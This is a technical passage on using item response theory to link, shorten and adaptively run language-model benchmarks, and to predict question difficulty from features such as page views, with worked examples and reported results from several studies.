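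Linking two tests through shared models assumes that each model has the same ability on both. Suppose a panel of models gets 80% on a history test and 50% on a medical one. The medical questions may be harder, or the models may know less about medicine. Linking treats the whole gap as a difference in question difficulty, and the data can't show whether this is right. This uncertainty doesn't matter for ranking the models if they all have the same balance of knowledge, but it does if some are relatively strong in medicine.

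The shared models also have to be identical in both tests. They can differ if a developer updates a model without changing its name, or if a model runs with a search tool in only one test.

### A simulation with gaps in the table

Published results usually cover only some combinations of models and benchmarks, which makes averages misleading. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated four sets of results for systems with known abilities. In the three incomplete sets, a weak system had scores only on easy tests, and the best system had scores mostly or only on hard ones. Kang ranked the systems by average score and by estimated 2PL ability. The table shows how well each ranking correlated with the true ranking, averaged over 20 runs.

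| Simulated scenario | Cells filled | Average score | 2PL ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Drug trials | 65% | 0.922 | 0.996 |
| Self-driving cars | 60% | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| Security products | 67% | 0.809 | 1.000 |

In the drug trials, the ninth-best of ten drugs ranked sixth by average score because only hospitals with easy cases had tested it. When every hospital tested every drug, average scores ranked the drugs correctly.

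Kang generated the answers from a 2PL model and cautions that real evaluations may not follow one. Every simulated system therefore had a single ability, the assumption most likely to fail in practice. Each filled cell also contained 200 to 1,000 trials, so a "test" here is more like a whole benchmark than a single factual question. The near-perfect correlations are an upper limit on what to expect from real data. The failure of averaging is more general, because it requires only that tests differ in difficulty and that weaker systems tend to take easier ones.

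Joint fitting also needs enough overlap. In Kang's simulations, every system took at least two tests and every test had results from at least three systems.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this approach to real benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the original method. They fitted

score = σ(α(C − D))

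where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the 2PL with a whole benchmark in place of a question, and a score between 0% and 100% in place of a right or wrong answer. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of the possible combinations. To ensure enough overlap, they left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

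Standard IRT uses answers to individual questions, but many benchmarks publish only average scores, so Ho and colleagues used those. This let them cover far more tests and a longer period, but a benchmark's slope can then be shallow because its questions vary widely in difficulty, even if each one separates models well. Suppose all of a benchmark's questions have a discrimination of 1, with half at a difficulty of −2 and half at 2. As a model's ability rises from 0 to 1, its expected score rises from 50% to only 61%. On a single question with the same discrimination and a difficulty of 0, it would rise from 50% to 73%.

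Using averages also makes the result depend on how testers group questions into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and reporting them separately gives its questions roughly twice as much weight. They also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models score close to zero on them and such scores give little information about where the curve rises.

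Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* reports that the current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. The index rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero, and adjusts the maximum for benchmarks with a known share of faulty questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian fit that gives each model a 90% interval. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so these two scores have no uncertainty and every other model's interval is relative to them.

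Users can convert an index value into an expected score. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, 0.08 and 0.21. When a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

Two features of the data limit how precisely the index can compare models. Some scores come from developers, who may report only the favourable ones. Epoch AI tries to offset this with its own tests and independent leaderboards. The index also takes each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort. This suits a measure of peak capability, but it means one index value can combine results from several settings. The setting matters for factual reliability because one that produces more correct answers may also produce fewer abstentions.

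Anthropic built its own version of the index when it assessed its model Claude Mythos Preview. It combined Epoch's public data with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, covering about 300 models. Few models and evaluations appear in both parts of the data, so Anthropic warns that its values aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. It also found that most of the benchmarks were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which made its position on the index especially uncertain.

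### Separate fits in a shared repository

Epoch's method would need models' answers to individual questions to link benchmarks question by question. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a public repository of evaluation results in a common format, which can include a model's answer to each question. By May 2026 the repository covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

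As a demonstration, they fitted a separate Rasch model to each of three datasets: GPQA Diamond (198 questions, 69 models); JudgeBench, which tests how well models judge other models' answers (350 questions, 55 models); and Wordle Arena, a set of word puzzles (63 items, 46 models). They don't describe any step that links the three scales.

Batzner and colleagues conclude that the Wordle Arena items are generally harder and vary more in difficulty. The conclusion about variation is reasonable, because the Rasch model uses the same unit in every fit. The conclusion that the items are harder is less secure, because each scale's zero depends on which models took that test. The Wordle items may look harder partly because weaker models attempted them. If some models took more than one of the tests, a joint fit could check this.

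The repository's records also often lack information that a reliable link would need. On average across its 31 source formats, only 27% of records include the platform that ran the model, and 23% include the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Such details can greatly affect scores. LLaMA 65B has two published MMLU scores from different evaluation software, 63.7% and 48.8%, which differ by at least 0.6 units on the Rasch scale.

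Questions with the same identification number can differ between runs of the same test. Batzner and colleagues repeated an official test in which models decide whether two product listings describe the same item. The official and repeated runs each had 1,000 examples with matching identification numbers, but none of the examples were the same. A change in a software library had reordered the source data, so the same random seed picked different pairs of listings. Linking the runs by identification number would have treated 1,000 pairs of different questions as anchors. The repository avoids this by matching examples on a fingerprint calculated from the text of the prompt and the correct answer.

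On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of individual scores matched across the official and repeated runs. Batzner and colleagues attribute the mismatches mainly to randomness in the models' answers.

### One benchmark on two leaderboards

Differences in procedure can shift the results for a whole group of models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* combined MMLU results from two leaderboards, the Open LLM Leaderboard and HELM. The Open LLM Leaderboard records the probability a model assigns to the correct option, while HELM records whether the model's chosen answer is right. Fractional-response IRT handles both kinds of data by assuming they have the same expected value, σ(a(θ − b)) in the notation used here. A probability of 0.7 then counts in the fit like seven correct answers out of ten.

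The combined data contained 6,544 model entries. Of these, 6,465 appeared only on the Open LLM Leaderboard, 57 only in HELM and 22 on both. The paper fitted a separate 2PL for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, giving each shared model one ability per subject. It then held the question parameters fixed and estimated the shared models' abilities from each leaderboard alone.

HELM tended to give the same models higher abilities than the Open LLM Leaderboard did. Much of the gap seems to come from how the leaderboards record answers. Suppose a model assigns 60% to the correct option on every question. The Open LLM Leaderboard would record 0.6 each time, while HELM would record a correct answer each time if the model always chose its most probable option. When the paper converted the Open LLM Leaderboard's probabilities into right or wrong answers this way, overall accuracy came much closer to HELM's.

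The 57 models found only in HELM, which include a version of GPT-4, may therefore appear more able than they are relative to the thousands found only on the other leaderboard. The 22 shared models revealed the problem, but subtracting their average shift wouldn't fully solve it, because the differences that remained after the conversion varied in size and even direction between models and subjects.

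Combining the sources didn't always improve precision. The typical standard error of a shared model's ability was 0.13 using the Open LLM Leaderboard alone, 0.50 using HELM alone and 0.18 using both. HELM's right-or-wrong records are noisier, but the method gave them the same weight as the Open LLM Leaderboard's. The benefit of combining the leaderboards was therefore that it covered more models, though the paper warns that this doesn't make the two procedures equivalent.

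### A common scale can combine different abilities

Linking puts results on one scale, but it doesn't make two tests measure the same thing. The mean-sigma formula produces values for A and B whether the anchors connect two history tests or a history test and a coding test.

Epoch AI reports that the correlations between individual benchmarks and the Epoch index range from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. These figures are somewhat inflated because each benchmark helps determine the index. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Anthropic's models do better on software engineering and worse on mathematics than expected from their general index values, although the gap in mathematics may be narrowing. A Claude model whose results come mostly from coding tests would therefore probably get an index value that is too high.

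Similarly, models that reason equally well can differ in knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tie on HLE-Diamond's reasoning questions but score differently on its knowledge questions, and a single capability value for each model can't reproduce both results.

Adding more shared models doesn't remove this problem. Suppose that, after linking, a model's abilities on two tests typically differ by 0.4 units because the tests require somewhat different knowledge. With 40 shared models, the shift between the scales has a standard error of only about 0.06. But if a new model took only the first test, its ability on the second is still uncertain by 0.4 units. For a question it is predicted to get right half the time, its chance of answering correctly is therefore uncertain by about 10 percentage points.

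### What a factual scale would need

The Epoch index isn't a scale of factual reliability. Its 59 benchmarks include two factual ones, SimpleQA Verified and TriviaQA, but most test other skills, and a single score for each benchmark doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. The MMLU analysis links individual questions, but only within one multiple-choice benchmark. The fits from Every Eval Ever remain separate.

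A scale that links several factual benchmarks question by question would need:

- **Item-level responses.** Testers need the graded answer to each question to estimate difficulties and find bad anchors. Benchmark owners could publish these with fingerprints of the questions, and keep the text private to prevent leaks.
- **Shared models.** Models from several families, both weak and strong, should take every benchmark in the same configuration.
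- **The same prompt and abstention rule.** If one benchmark discourages guessing, as AA-Omniscience does, and another encourages it, a link based on correct answers will mistake caution for a lack of knowledge. A tester who models abstention as a separate trait has to link that scale too.
- **The same grader.** A strict grader makes one benchmark's questions look harder, and the link can't correct this if the grader penalises some models' style more than others'.
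- **The same tool access.** Results that models obtain with a search tool say little about what they know without it.

Access is probably a bigger obstacle than cost. Artificial Analysis has removed its published questions from AA-Omniscience, so it would have to run that benchmark itself. AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA Verified have 4,000 questions between them, and Batzner and colleagues assume a cost of about $1 per 1,000 short questions for a mid-priced model, including automatic grading. Testing 40 such models on both benchmarks would then cost around $150. Models that reason at length before answering could cost many times more, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of developing a benchmark.

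The tester should then check the link on models that weren't used to make it. One way is to link the benchmarks using some model families, use the other families' answers on the first benchmark to predict their results on the second, and compare the predictions with the actual results. Large errors for particular families would show that the benchmarks don't measure the same ability closely enough to be used interchangeably.

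## Estimating a full score from a short or adaptive test

People most often apply IRT to language models to save money by asking fewer questions. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) reports that running one model on HELM takes more than 4,000 GPU hours, or over $10,000 in fees for a commercial model. Developers also test the same model many times while they train it. If past models have answered every question on a benchmark, a tester can use those answers to predict a new model's full score from its answers to a small share of the questions.

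### A fixed short test

A fixed short test gives every new model the same questions. It takes five steps:

1. Fit an IRT model to the past models' answers to get each question's parameters.
2. Select a small set of questions, such as those with the most information across the usual range of abilities. Maia Polo and colleagues instead grouped questions with similar parameters into clusters and took the one nearest the centre of each cluster.
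3. Give the new model these questions and estimate its ability θ, holding the questions' parameters fixed.
4. Use θ to calculate the model's chance of answering each of the remaining questions correctly.
5. Add these chances to the number of correct answers and divide by the total number of questions.

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly from a benchmark of 1,000, and its predicted chance of answering each of the other 900 correctly averages 60%. Its estimated full score is (70 + 540) / 1,000 = 61%. Its 70% score on the 100 questions would be too high an estimate because those questions were easier than the rest.

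On MMLU, 100 questions are less than 1% of the benchmark, so nearly all of the estimated score comes from predictions. To guard against a badly fitting IRT model, Maia Polo and colleagues mix this estimate with a direct one, the share of selected questions answered correctly, weighted by the size of each question's cluster. The direct estimate gets the weight

λ = e² / (e² + s²)

where e is the typical error of the IRT predictions for past models and s is the standard error of the direct estimate. If e is 2 percentage points and s is 4.6, the direct estimate gets 16% of the weight.

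### One step of an adaptive test

An adaptive test starts from the same calibration but chooses each question using the answers so far. Suppose the tester knows nothing about a new model and starts with the standard normal prior, so the estimate of θ is 0 with a standard error of 1. Three questions are available:

| Question | a | b | Information at θ = 0 | Information if B is right (θ = 0.75) | Information if B is wrong (θ = −0.32) |
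|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 0.79 | – | – |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.04 |

The tester asks B, the most informative question. The new estimate is the θ that best fits the prior and the answer together, which is 0.75 if the model gets B right and −0.32 if it gets B wrong. A right answer moves the estimate further because the model had only a 27% chance of giving one. The most informative remaining question is C after a right answer and A after a wrong one.

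The standard error has fallen to about 0.72 or 0.81. The tester repeats the step until the error drops below a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.3 and perfectly matched questions with a = 2, this would take 11 questions. The tester can then predict the remaining answers in the same way as for a fixed test.

### tinyBenchmarks and metabench

Maia Polo and colleagues used 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined six benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, with about 29,000 questions in total. With 100 questions per benchmark, their estimates of the full score were off by about 2 percentage points on average. On MMLU, the error was 1.9 points for the newest models. When they chose the test models at random, the MMLU error was at most 4 points for all but one very weak model.

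metabench, from 2025, shortened the same six benchmarks to an average of 143 questions each, selected for their information. Later comparisons of the two tests gave mixed results. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* found that both were fairly good at predicting how a model would rank on a related benchmark. But when the researchers followed a model through training, tinyBenchmarks scores jumped around more from one checkpoint to the next than plain accuracy on 100 random questions did.

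### Adaptive tests of capability

Fluid Benchmarking, the method that paper introduced in 2025, is an adaptive test with a fixed length. For each of the six leaderboard benchmarks, the researchers fitted a 2PL to the results of 102 language models. They then tested checkpoints of six other models and compared each checkpoint's rank with its rank by accuracy on a second benchmark of the same skill. With 10 questions, the ranks differed by an average of 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for accuracy on 10 random questions. Scoring the random questions with IRT reduced the difference to 14.1 places, so more than half of the improvement came from the scoring and the rest from the choice of questions. With 500 questions, the adaptive test was 0.8 places better than accuracy on random questions.

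The adaptive test also nearly always avoided mislabelled questions, because wrong answer keys tend to lower a question's discrimination. An adaptive test of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.01 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.75 in a random selection. The number of questions needed for a given precision varied a lot. For one model on HellaSwag, it rose from about 20 early in training to more than 80 midway through.

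ATLAS, a method by Li and colleagues, varies the test length in this way. It uses a 3PL calibrated on about 90% of more than 3,000 models. At each step it picks at random among the five most informative questions, so that models don't all take the same ones. It asks at least 30 questions, then stops when the standard error reaches a set limit or after 500 questions. The table shows the average errors on TruthfulQA, measured against the results from all the calibrated questions.

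| Test | Questions | Error in ability | Error in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 100 | 0.103 | 2.1 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 97 | 0.145 | 2.5 |
| metabench, main version | 154 | 0.084 | 1.7 |
| metabench, second version | 136 | 0.072 | 2.1 |
| ATLAS, standard error 0.1 | 48 | 0.064 | 2.3 |
| ATLAS, standard error 0.3 | 30 | 0.071 | 2.3 |

ATLAS estimated ability with the lowest error, but it predicted accuracy slightly less well than 100 random questions did, though it used only a third to a half as many. Adaptive selection is more useful for ranking models than for estimating how often a model is right.

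On WinoGrande, every method's predicted accuracy was off by about 5 points, whether it used 32 questions or 133. Simply averaging the scores on 100 random questions would give an expected error of at most 4 points, whatever the model's accuracy, so most of the error probably came from the IRT predictions rather than from too few answers. The stated standard errors can also be too small. A standard error of 0.1 implies an average error of about 0.08 in ability, but the actual average was 0.155 on WinoGrande (70 questions) and 0.157 on HellaSwag (41 questions).

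### Ten questions for a safety benchmark

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built short tests from their eight safety benchmarks and tried them on models left out of the calibration. Rankings based on about ten adaptive questions had correlations of 0.92–0.94 with the full rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. Errors in the estimated scores were 18–34% lower than with ten random questions. The advantage shrank to 4–21% with 25 questions, and with 50 questions random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

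Truthfulness was harder to measure with so few questions. A fixed 25-question test of the truthfulness factor estimated TruthfulQA scores with a typical error of 5.2 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for randomly chosen questions. Its ranking of the models correlated at only 0.73 with the ranking from the full TruthfulQA benchmark.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva et al., 2026) applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks. Wherever the adaptive test reached a rank correlation above 0.90 with the full benchmark, it needed at least 80% fewer questions. The reduction on AIR-Bench 2024 was 99.9%, from 5,694 questions to about six. Fixed subsets cut almost as much, between 80% and 99.8%. Each correlation compares rankings of ten held-out models. Six answers may be enough to rank ten very different models, but they can't show whether a model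 fails on 1% or 5% of requests.

### Answers with partial credit

Many tasks, such as summarising or translating a text, have no single right answer, so graders give a score between 0 and 1. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) extends adaptive testing to such scores. It keeps the Rasch curve μ = σ(θ − b) for the expected score and assumes that actual scores have variance kμ(1 − μ) around it, where k measures how noisy the scoring is. When k is 1, the variance is the same as for right-or-wrong answers.

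Their test also bases its stopping rule on the ranking instead of each model's standard error. Once two neighbouring models differ with 95% confidence, it gives them no more questions and moves on to pairs that are still close, giving priority to the model that is cheaper to run. Balkır and colleagues tested this on five benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, ranking four new models at a time. Using 2% of the questions, the test reached a Kendall correlation of 0.75 with the full ranking, compared with 0.62 for random questions. With four models, this corresponds to an average of about 0.75 pairs out of six in the wrong order, compared with 1.1 for random questions. The order was correct for 99% of the pairs that the test treated as settled.

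Calibration required 17 models to answer every question at four temperature settings. Balkır and colleagues calculate that the savings make up for this work only after about 70 further evaluations, so a laboratory that tests a few models a year would do better to run the full benchmark.

*Toward a Unified Framework for Data-Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses one statistical model for both right-or-wrong and continuous scores. It gives each language model a general ability plus an adjustment for each benchmark or scoring method. Across 70 language models and five benchmarks, a random 3% of the questions was enough for stable ability estimates. Sharing information between benchmarks or scoring methods reduced prediction errors by up to 10%.

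### Predicting scores on other tasks

A short test can also predict scores on tasks that a new model hasn't taken. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 65 models to 109,564 questions covering 163 tasks. They calibrated a multidimensional IRT model on 55 of the models and tested the other ten, repeating this with 20 random splits. The IRT model combines a general ability, which affects every question, with several more specific ones. Because a single standard error can't describe several abilities, the adaptive test picks the question that should most reduce uncertainty in the predicted scores on the target tasks.

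After 16 questions, the predicted scores on 112 held-out tasks were off by less than 7 percentage points on average. After 128 questions, the average error was less than 6 points, so asking eight times as many questions seems to have improved the predictions only slightly. Up to 3.5 points of the error could be due to chance, because each target score is based on only 128 questions.

The ten tested models had not taken the tasks before, but the questions' IRT parameters had already been estimated from the other 55 models' answers. The result therefore doesn't show that 16 questions can predict performance on a benchmark that no model has taken. The main analysis also excluded reasoning models.

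Krumdick and colleagues measured test length in tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, as well as in questions. Some questions used 60 times as many tokens as others. They reached an error of 7 points with 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000 by choosing the questions with the most information per token.

### New models that are stronger than the old ones

All of these methods assume that a new model's answers will follow the same patterns as those of past models. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested this assumption for 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. One experiment divided the models at random, and the other calibrated on the weakest half and predicted the scores of the strongest 30%. The table gives average errors in percentage points for tests of 50, 100 and 200 questions.

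| Method | Similar models: 50 / 100 / 200 | Stronger models: 50 / 100 / 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of random questions | 4.8 / 3.3 / 2.1 | 4.6 / 3.1 / 2.0 |
| IRT predictions | 3.5 / 2.1 / 1.3 | 5.1 / 3.7 / 3.0 |
| IRT predictions mixed with a direct estimate | 3.3 / 2.1 / 1.4 | 4.7 / 3.4 / 2.5 |
| Regression on random questions | 2.9 / 2.1 / 1.5 | 13.6 / 12.1 / 11.1 |
| Random questions with a correction (AIPW) | 3.3 / 2.3 / 1.8 | 4.0 / 2.8 / 2.0 |

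For similar models, the mixed IRT method was as accurate as a plain average over twice as many random questions. For stronger models, it was worse than a plain average over the same number, and its disadvantage grew from 0.1 points with 50 questions to 0.5 with 200. More questions reduce sampling error but not bias in the predictions. The weight λ can't fully correct for this bias, because the tester estimates the typical error e from past models, for which the predictions work well.

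Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) was the only method that still beat the plain average for stronger models, though only barely with 200 questions. It uses past models to predict the new model's answer to every question, but uses these predictions only to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample. Suppose a model gets 70% of a random sample right, and its predicted scores are 65% on the sample and 60% on the rest of a large benchmark. The sample seems to be 5 points too easy, so the estimate is about 65%. If the predictions are too low by the same amount everywhere, the error cancels out.

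The experiment with stronger models was harder than normal practice, since testers normally calibrate on the best past models too. Error increases less in tests that divide models by date. Li and colleagues calibrated ARC, a set of school science questions, on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones. The error in predicted accuracy was 4.4 points, compared with 3.2 for a random division. But later models on an open leaderboard aren't necessarily stronger than earlier ones. The increase in error for a new frontier model probably depends on how much stronger it is than the models used for calibration.

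Questions selected for high discrimination lose information fastest as models improve. When a model's ability matches the difficulty of two questions, the one with a = 2 gives four times as much information as the one with a = 1. For a model two units above both questions, it gives only about two-thirds as much. An adaptive test would give such a model harder questions, but may not have any with useful difficulty estimates. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* explains that all the questions that no past model solved get practically the same difficulty, so the estimates don't separate questions slightly too hard for past models from those far too hard. These unsolved questions are also the most likely to have wrong answer keys. The remedy for the poor difficulty estimates is to recalibrate regularly with newer models, or to estimate the difficulty of unsolved questions from their text.

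### Few observations where errors are rare

An adaptive test selects questions that a model has about an even chance of answering correctly. But in many uses, people mostly ask questions that the model nearly always gets right, and they need to know how often it fails on those. A short test contains hardly any of them. Before calibrating their questions, Li and colleagues removed those that more than 95% of models answered correctly.

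The estimated error rate on easy questions depends on the shape of the fitted curve far from the observed answers. Under the Rasch model, a language model whose ability is five units above a question's difficulty should get it wrong 0.7% of the time. If the true curve levels off at 99% correct instead of 100%, the error rate is 1.7%, two and a half times as high. The tester would not notice the difference, because an adaptive test would almost never include such a question, which carries about 38 times less information than a well-matched one.

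An average error of 2 points in a predicted score is also too large to distinguish a model that is wrong 1% of the time from one that is wrong 3% of the time. A predicted share of correct answers doesn't show how many of the remaining responses are wrong and how many are abstentions.

Full benchmarks have a milder form of the same problem. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 adversarial prompts, Spagliardi and colleagues found that 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time. Two of them, scoring 95.7% and 99.9%, were nearly five units apart in ability. The higher score means one unsafe response in 1,000, which is compatible with a true failure rate from almost zero to 0.56%.

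Measuring an error rate of 1% with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points takes about 1,100 randomly chosen questions, and IRT can't reduce that number much without relying on predictions about easy questions. A tester can use a short adaptive test to rank models, then spend the money saved on a large random sample of the questions users will ask.

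## Predicting how hard a new question will be

Ordinary IRT estimates a question's difficulty from the answers to it, so it can't estimate the difficulty of a question that no language model has answered. The tester can only guess that a new question is about as hard as the average calibrated one. If the calibrated difficulties follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, the 95% interval for the new question's difficulty is almost eight units wide. A model whose ability equals the average difficulty could then have a chance of answering correctly anywhere from 2% to 98%.

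A tester can predict a new question's difficulty more accurately by using facts about the question, such as how famous its subject is or what kind of answer it needs.

### Difficulty as a function of features

Explanatory item response theory treats difficulty as a weighted sum of features plus an error term:

b_i = β₀ + β₁x_i1 + … + β_K x_iK + ε_i, with ε_i ~ N(0, τ²)

Each x is a feature of question i, such as the logarithm of its subject's page views. The tester estimates the weights β from calibrated questions. The error term ε_i is the part of the difficulty that the features don't explain, and τ is its standard deviation.

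*The Computational Assessment Stack* (2026) traces the approach from Fischer's linear logistic test model of 1973 to a general framework that De Boeck and Wilson published in 2004. According to *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026), the classical features are the mental operations an item requires. Fischer's model has no error term, so it treats two questions with the same features as equally hard. That might be nearly true of arithmetic exercises built from the same steps, but questions about two equally famous bridges can differ a lot in difficulty.

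The smaller τ is, the more precise the prediction. A prediction with τ = 0.5 is about as precise as an estimate from testing an average question on 19 models whose abilities follow a standard normal distribution. With τ = 1, the equivalent is about five models, and with τ = 1.5, only about two.

Leaving out the error term also makes models look too reliable on easy questions. A model whose ability is three units above a question's difficulty has a 4.7% chance of getting it wrong. If three units is only the predicted gap and τ is 1.5, the average chance of an error is 9.7%, because questions harder than predicted add more errors than the easier ones remove.

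Testers can estimate the weights and τ in the same fit as the abilities, or fit the difficulties first and then run a regression on them. In the second method, the residuals include the estimation error in the difficulties, so their standard deviation overstates τ. With 30 models, that error is about 0.40 for an average question, so a residual standard deviation of 1.0 would mean that τ is about 0.92.

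Features also help predict the difficulty of questions that every tested model has missed. If one of these questions is about a well-known city and another is about a tiny village, the village question is probably harder.

### A worked example with page views

Take six invented questions that a tester has already calibrated:

| Question | Monthly page views | log₁₀ of views | Fitted difficulty | Difficulty on the line |
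|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding year of a village | 10 | 1 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Publisher of a regional journal | 100 | 2 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Opening year of a bridge | 1,000 | 3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Country in which a lake lies | 1,000 | 3 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Architect of a museum | 10,000 | 4 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Birthplace of a famous painter | 100,000 | 5 | −1.8 | −1.7 |

The least-squares line is b = 3.3 − 1.0 × log₁₀(views), so a tenfold increase in page views makes a question one unit easier. The line explains 82% of the variance in difficulty, and the scatter around it has a standard deviation of 0.73.

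Now suppose that a new question asks for the founding year of a sports club whose page gets 100 views a month. Its predicted difficulty is 3.3 − 2.0 = 1.3. The 95% prediction interval is

1.3 ± 2.78 × 0.73 × √(1 + 1/6 + 1/10) = 1.3 ± 2.3

or −1.0 to 3.6. The 2.78 comes from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom. A model with an ability of 1 has a 43% chance of success at the predicted difficulty, but the chance is 88% at the lower end of the interval and 7% at the upper end.

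Calibrating hundreds of questions would determine the line almost exactly, but the interval would still be 1.3 ± 1.4 if the scatter stayed the same. The chance of success would then range from 15% to 76%. Narrowing the interval further would require better features. In the table, both questions about years are harder than the line predicts, so the sports club question probably is too.

### How much rarity explains

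Two 2023 papers made rarity a standard explanation for factual errors. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of training documents that mention the relevant entity. Mallen and colleagues used PopQA, which measures popularity by Wikipedia page views, and found that models' memory was reliable only for popular subjects. The models they tested are now very old, but newer ones show the same pattern.

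Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 16 open models with 1 to 405 billion parameters for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They scored the references from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance, and fitted

quality = σ(1.48·log₁₀P + 0.46·log₁₀S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. This has the same form as the Rasch model, with an ability of 1.48·log₁₀P and a difficulty of 5.19 − 0.46·log₁₀S. A topic with a tenth as many publications is 0.46 units harder, and a model needs about twice as many parameters to compensate.

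The formula explains 60% of the variance. Model size accounts for 42 percentage points and the number of publications adds 18. But the data are averages over about ten references, and results for single facts probably vary more. The models' output also determined which references were included, so the ones they were least likely to get right may be missing.

Models tended to score higher on topics with more publications, with a median correlation of 0.55 across 38 models. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas. That example is misleading, because this model's scores had almost no correlation (0.02) with the number of publications across all the topics.

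*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) measured how often language models correctly answered questions about single facts, on subjects such as universities, bridges and towns. For the 78 questions with data on English page views, the correlation between log page views and the rate of correct answers was 0.77 (95% interval about 0.67 to 0.85). The number of Wikipedia language editions that cover the subject predicted the rate less well (correlation 0.50, over a larger set of questions), and it didn't improve the prediction once the regression included page views.

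A correlation of 0.77 means that page views explain 60% of the variance. If the same held for difficulties with a standard deviation of 2, τ would be about 1.3, and a prediction from page views would be as informative as testing the question on about three models. The correlation is probably lower for ordinary questions. Li deliberately sampled subjects from different levels of page views, which tends to raise a correlation. He also dropped questions that a stronger reference model missed and a weaker one got right, and their difficulty may be the least predictable.

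At the start of 2026, leading models still recalled rare facts less reliably than popular ones. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of its sample of Wikipedia pages. Gemini-3-Pro could reproduce 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones when given the preceding text from the page. The researchers then asked four questions about each fact without that text, and counted a fact as recalled only if the model usually got all four right. Of the facts it could reproduce, Gemini-3-Pro recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones when it answered without thinking first.

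Thinking raised these figures to 95.9% and 83.4%, so the gap fell from 21 percentage points to 12.5. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking narrows the popularity gap. In log-odds, the scale that IRT uses, the gap instead grew from about 1.2 to 1.5, because a percentage point near 100% is a larger change in log-odds. On this scale, thinking made both kinds of fact easier but did not reduce the effect of rarity.

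### The kind of fact and the language

Two facts about the same subject can differ greatly in difficulty. Li compared questions about founding or opening years with what the number of Wikipedia language editions would predict:

| Question | Number of questions | Correct answers above or below prediction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Founding year of a journal | 40 | +20 |
| Founding year of a university | 60 | +12 |
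| Founding year of a museum | 37 | −10 |
| Founding year of a sports club | 37 | −14 |
| Opening year of a bridge | 20 | −22 |
| Founding year of a town or other place | 44 | −31 |

The difference between journals and places is 51 points. Li attributes the difference to publication data appearing with a journal's name in many bibliographies, while a town's founding year may appear only in the history section of its own page. Part of the difference may also come from using language editions, the weaker measure of popularity.

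A subject's popularity also helps more with some kinds of fact than with others. For subjects with articles in one to five languages, models identified the name 30% of the time and the year 26% of the time. For subjects with articles in at least 16 languages, the figures were 73% and 47%. A regression with the same popularity slope for every kind of fact would miss this difference.

Questions about everyday information can be especially hard. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on little-known topics for which sources report two different answers. On average, models gave both answers to 38.7% of the questions about people, organisations and events, but to only 6.2% of those about consumer products and services. The second figure is low partly because models had to give both answers, and they gave just one of the two for 62.1% of the product questions.

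A question's direction also affects its difficulty. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 without thinking recalled 82.9% of facts when questions followed the order of the original text and 74.0% when they reversed it, which makes reversed questions about half a unit harder. Reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, so a weight for direction estimated on short-answer questions may not apply to another format.

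Some benchmarks already combine such features. *KGHaluBench* calculates difficulty as σ(α(Q − E)), where E is the subject's popularity and Q is the complexity of the requested facts. Popularity combines seven statistics, including page views and the number of references. The formula's S-shape comes from IRT, but the result is a number between 0 and 1 that is used to weight scores, so a tester can't subtract it from a model's ability.

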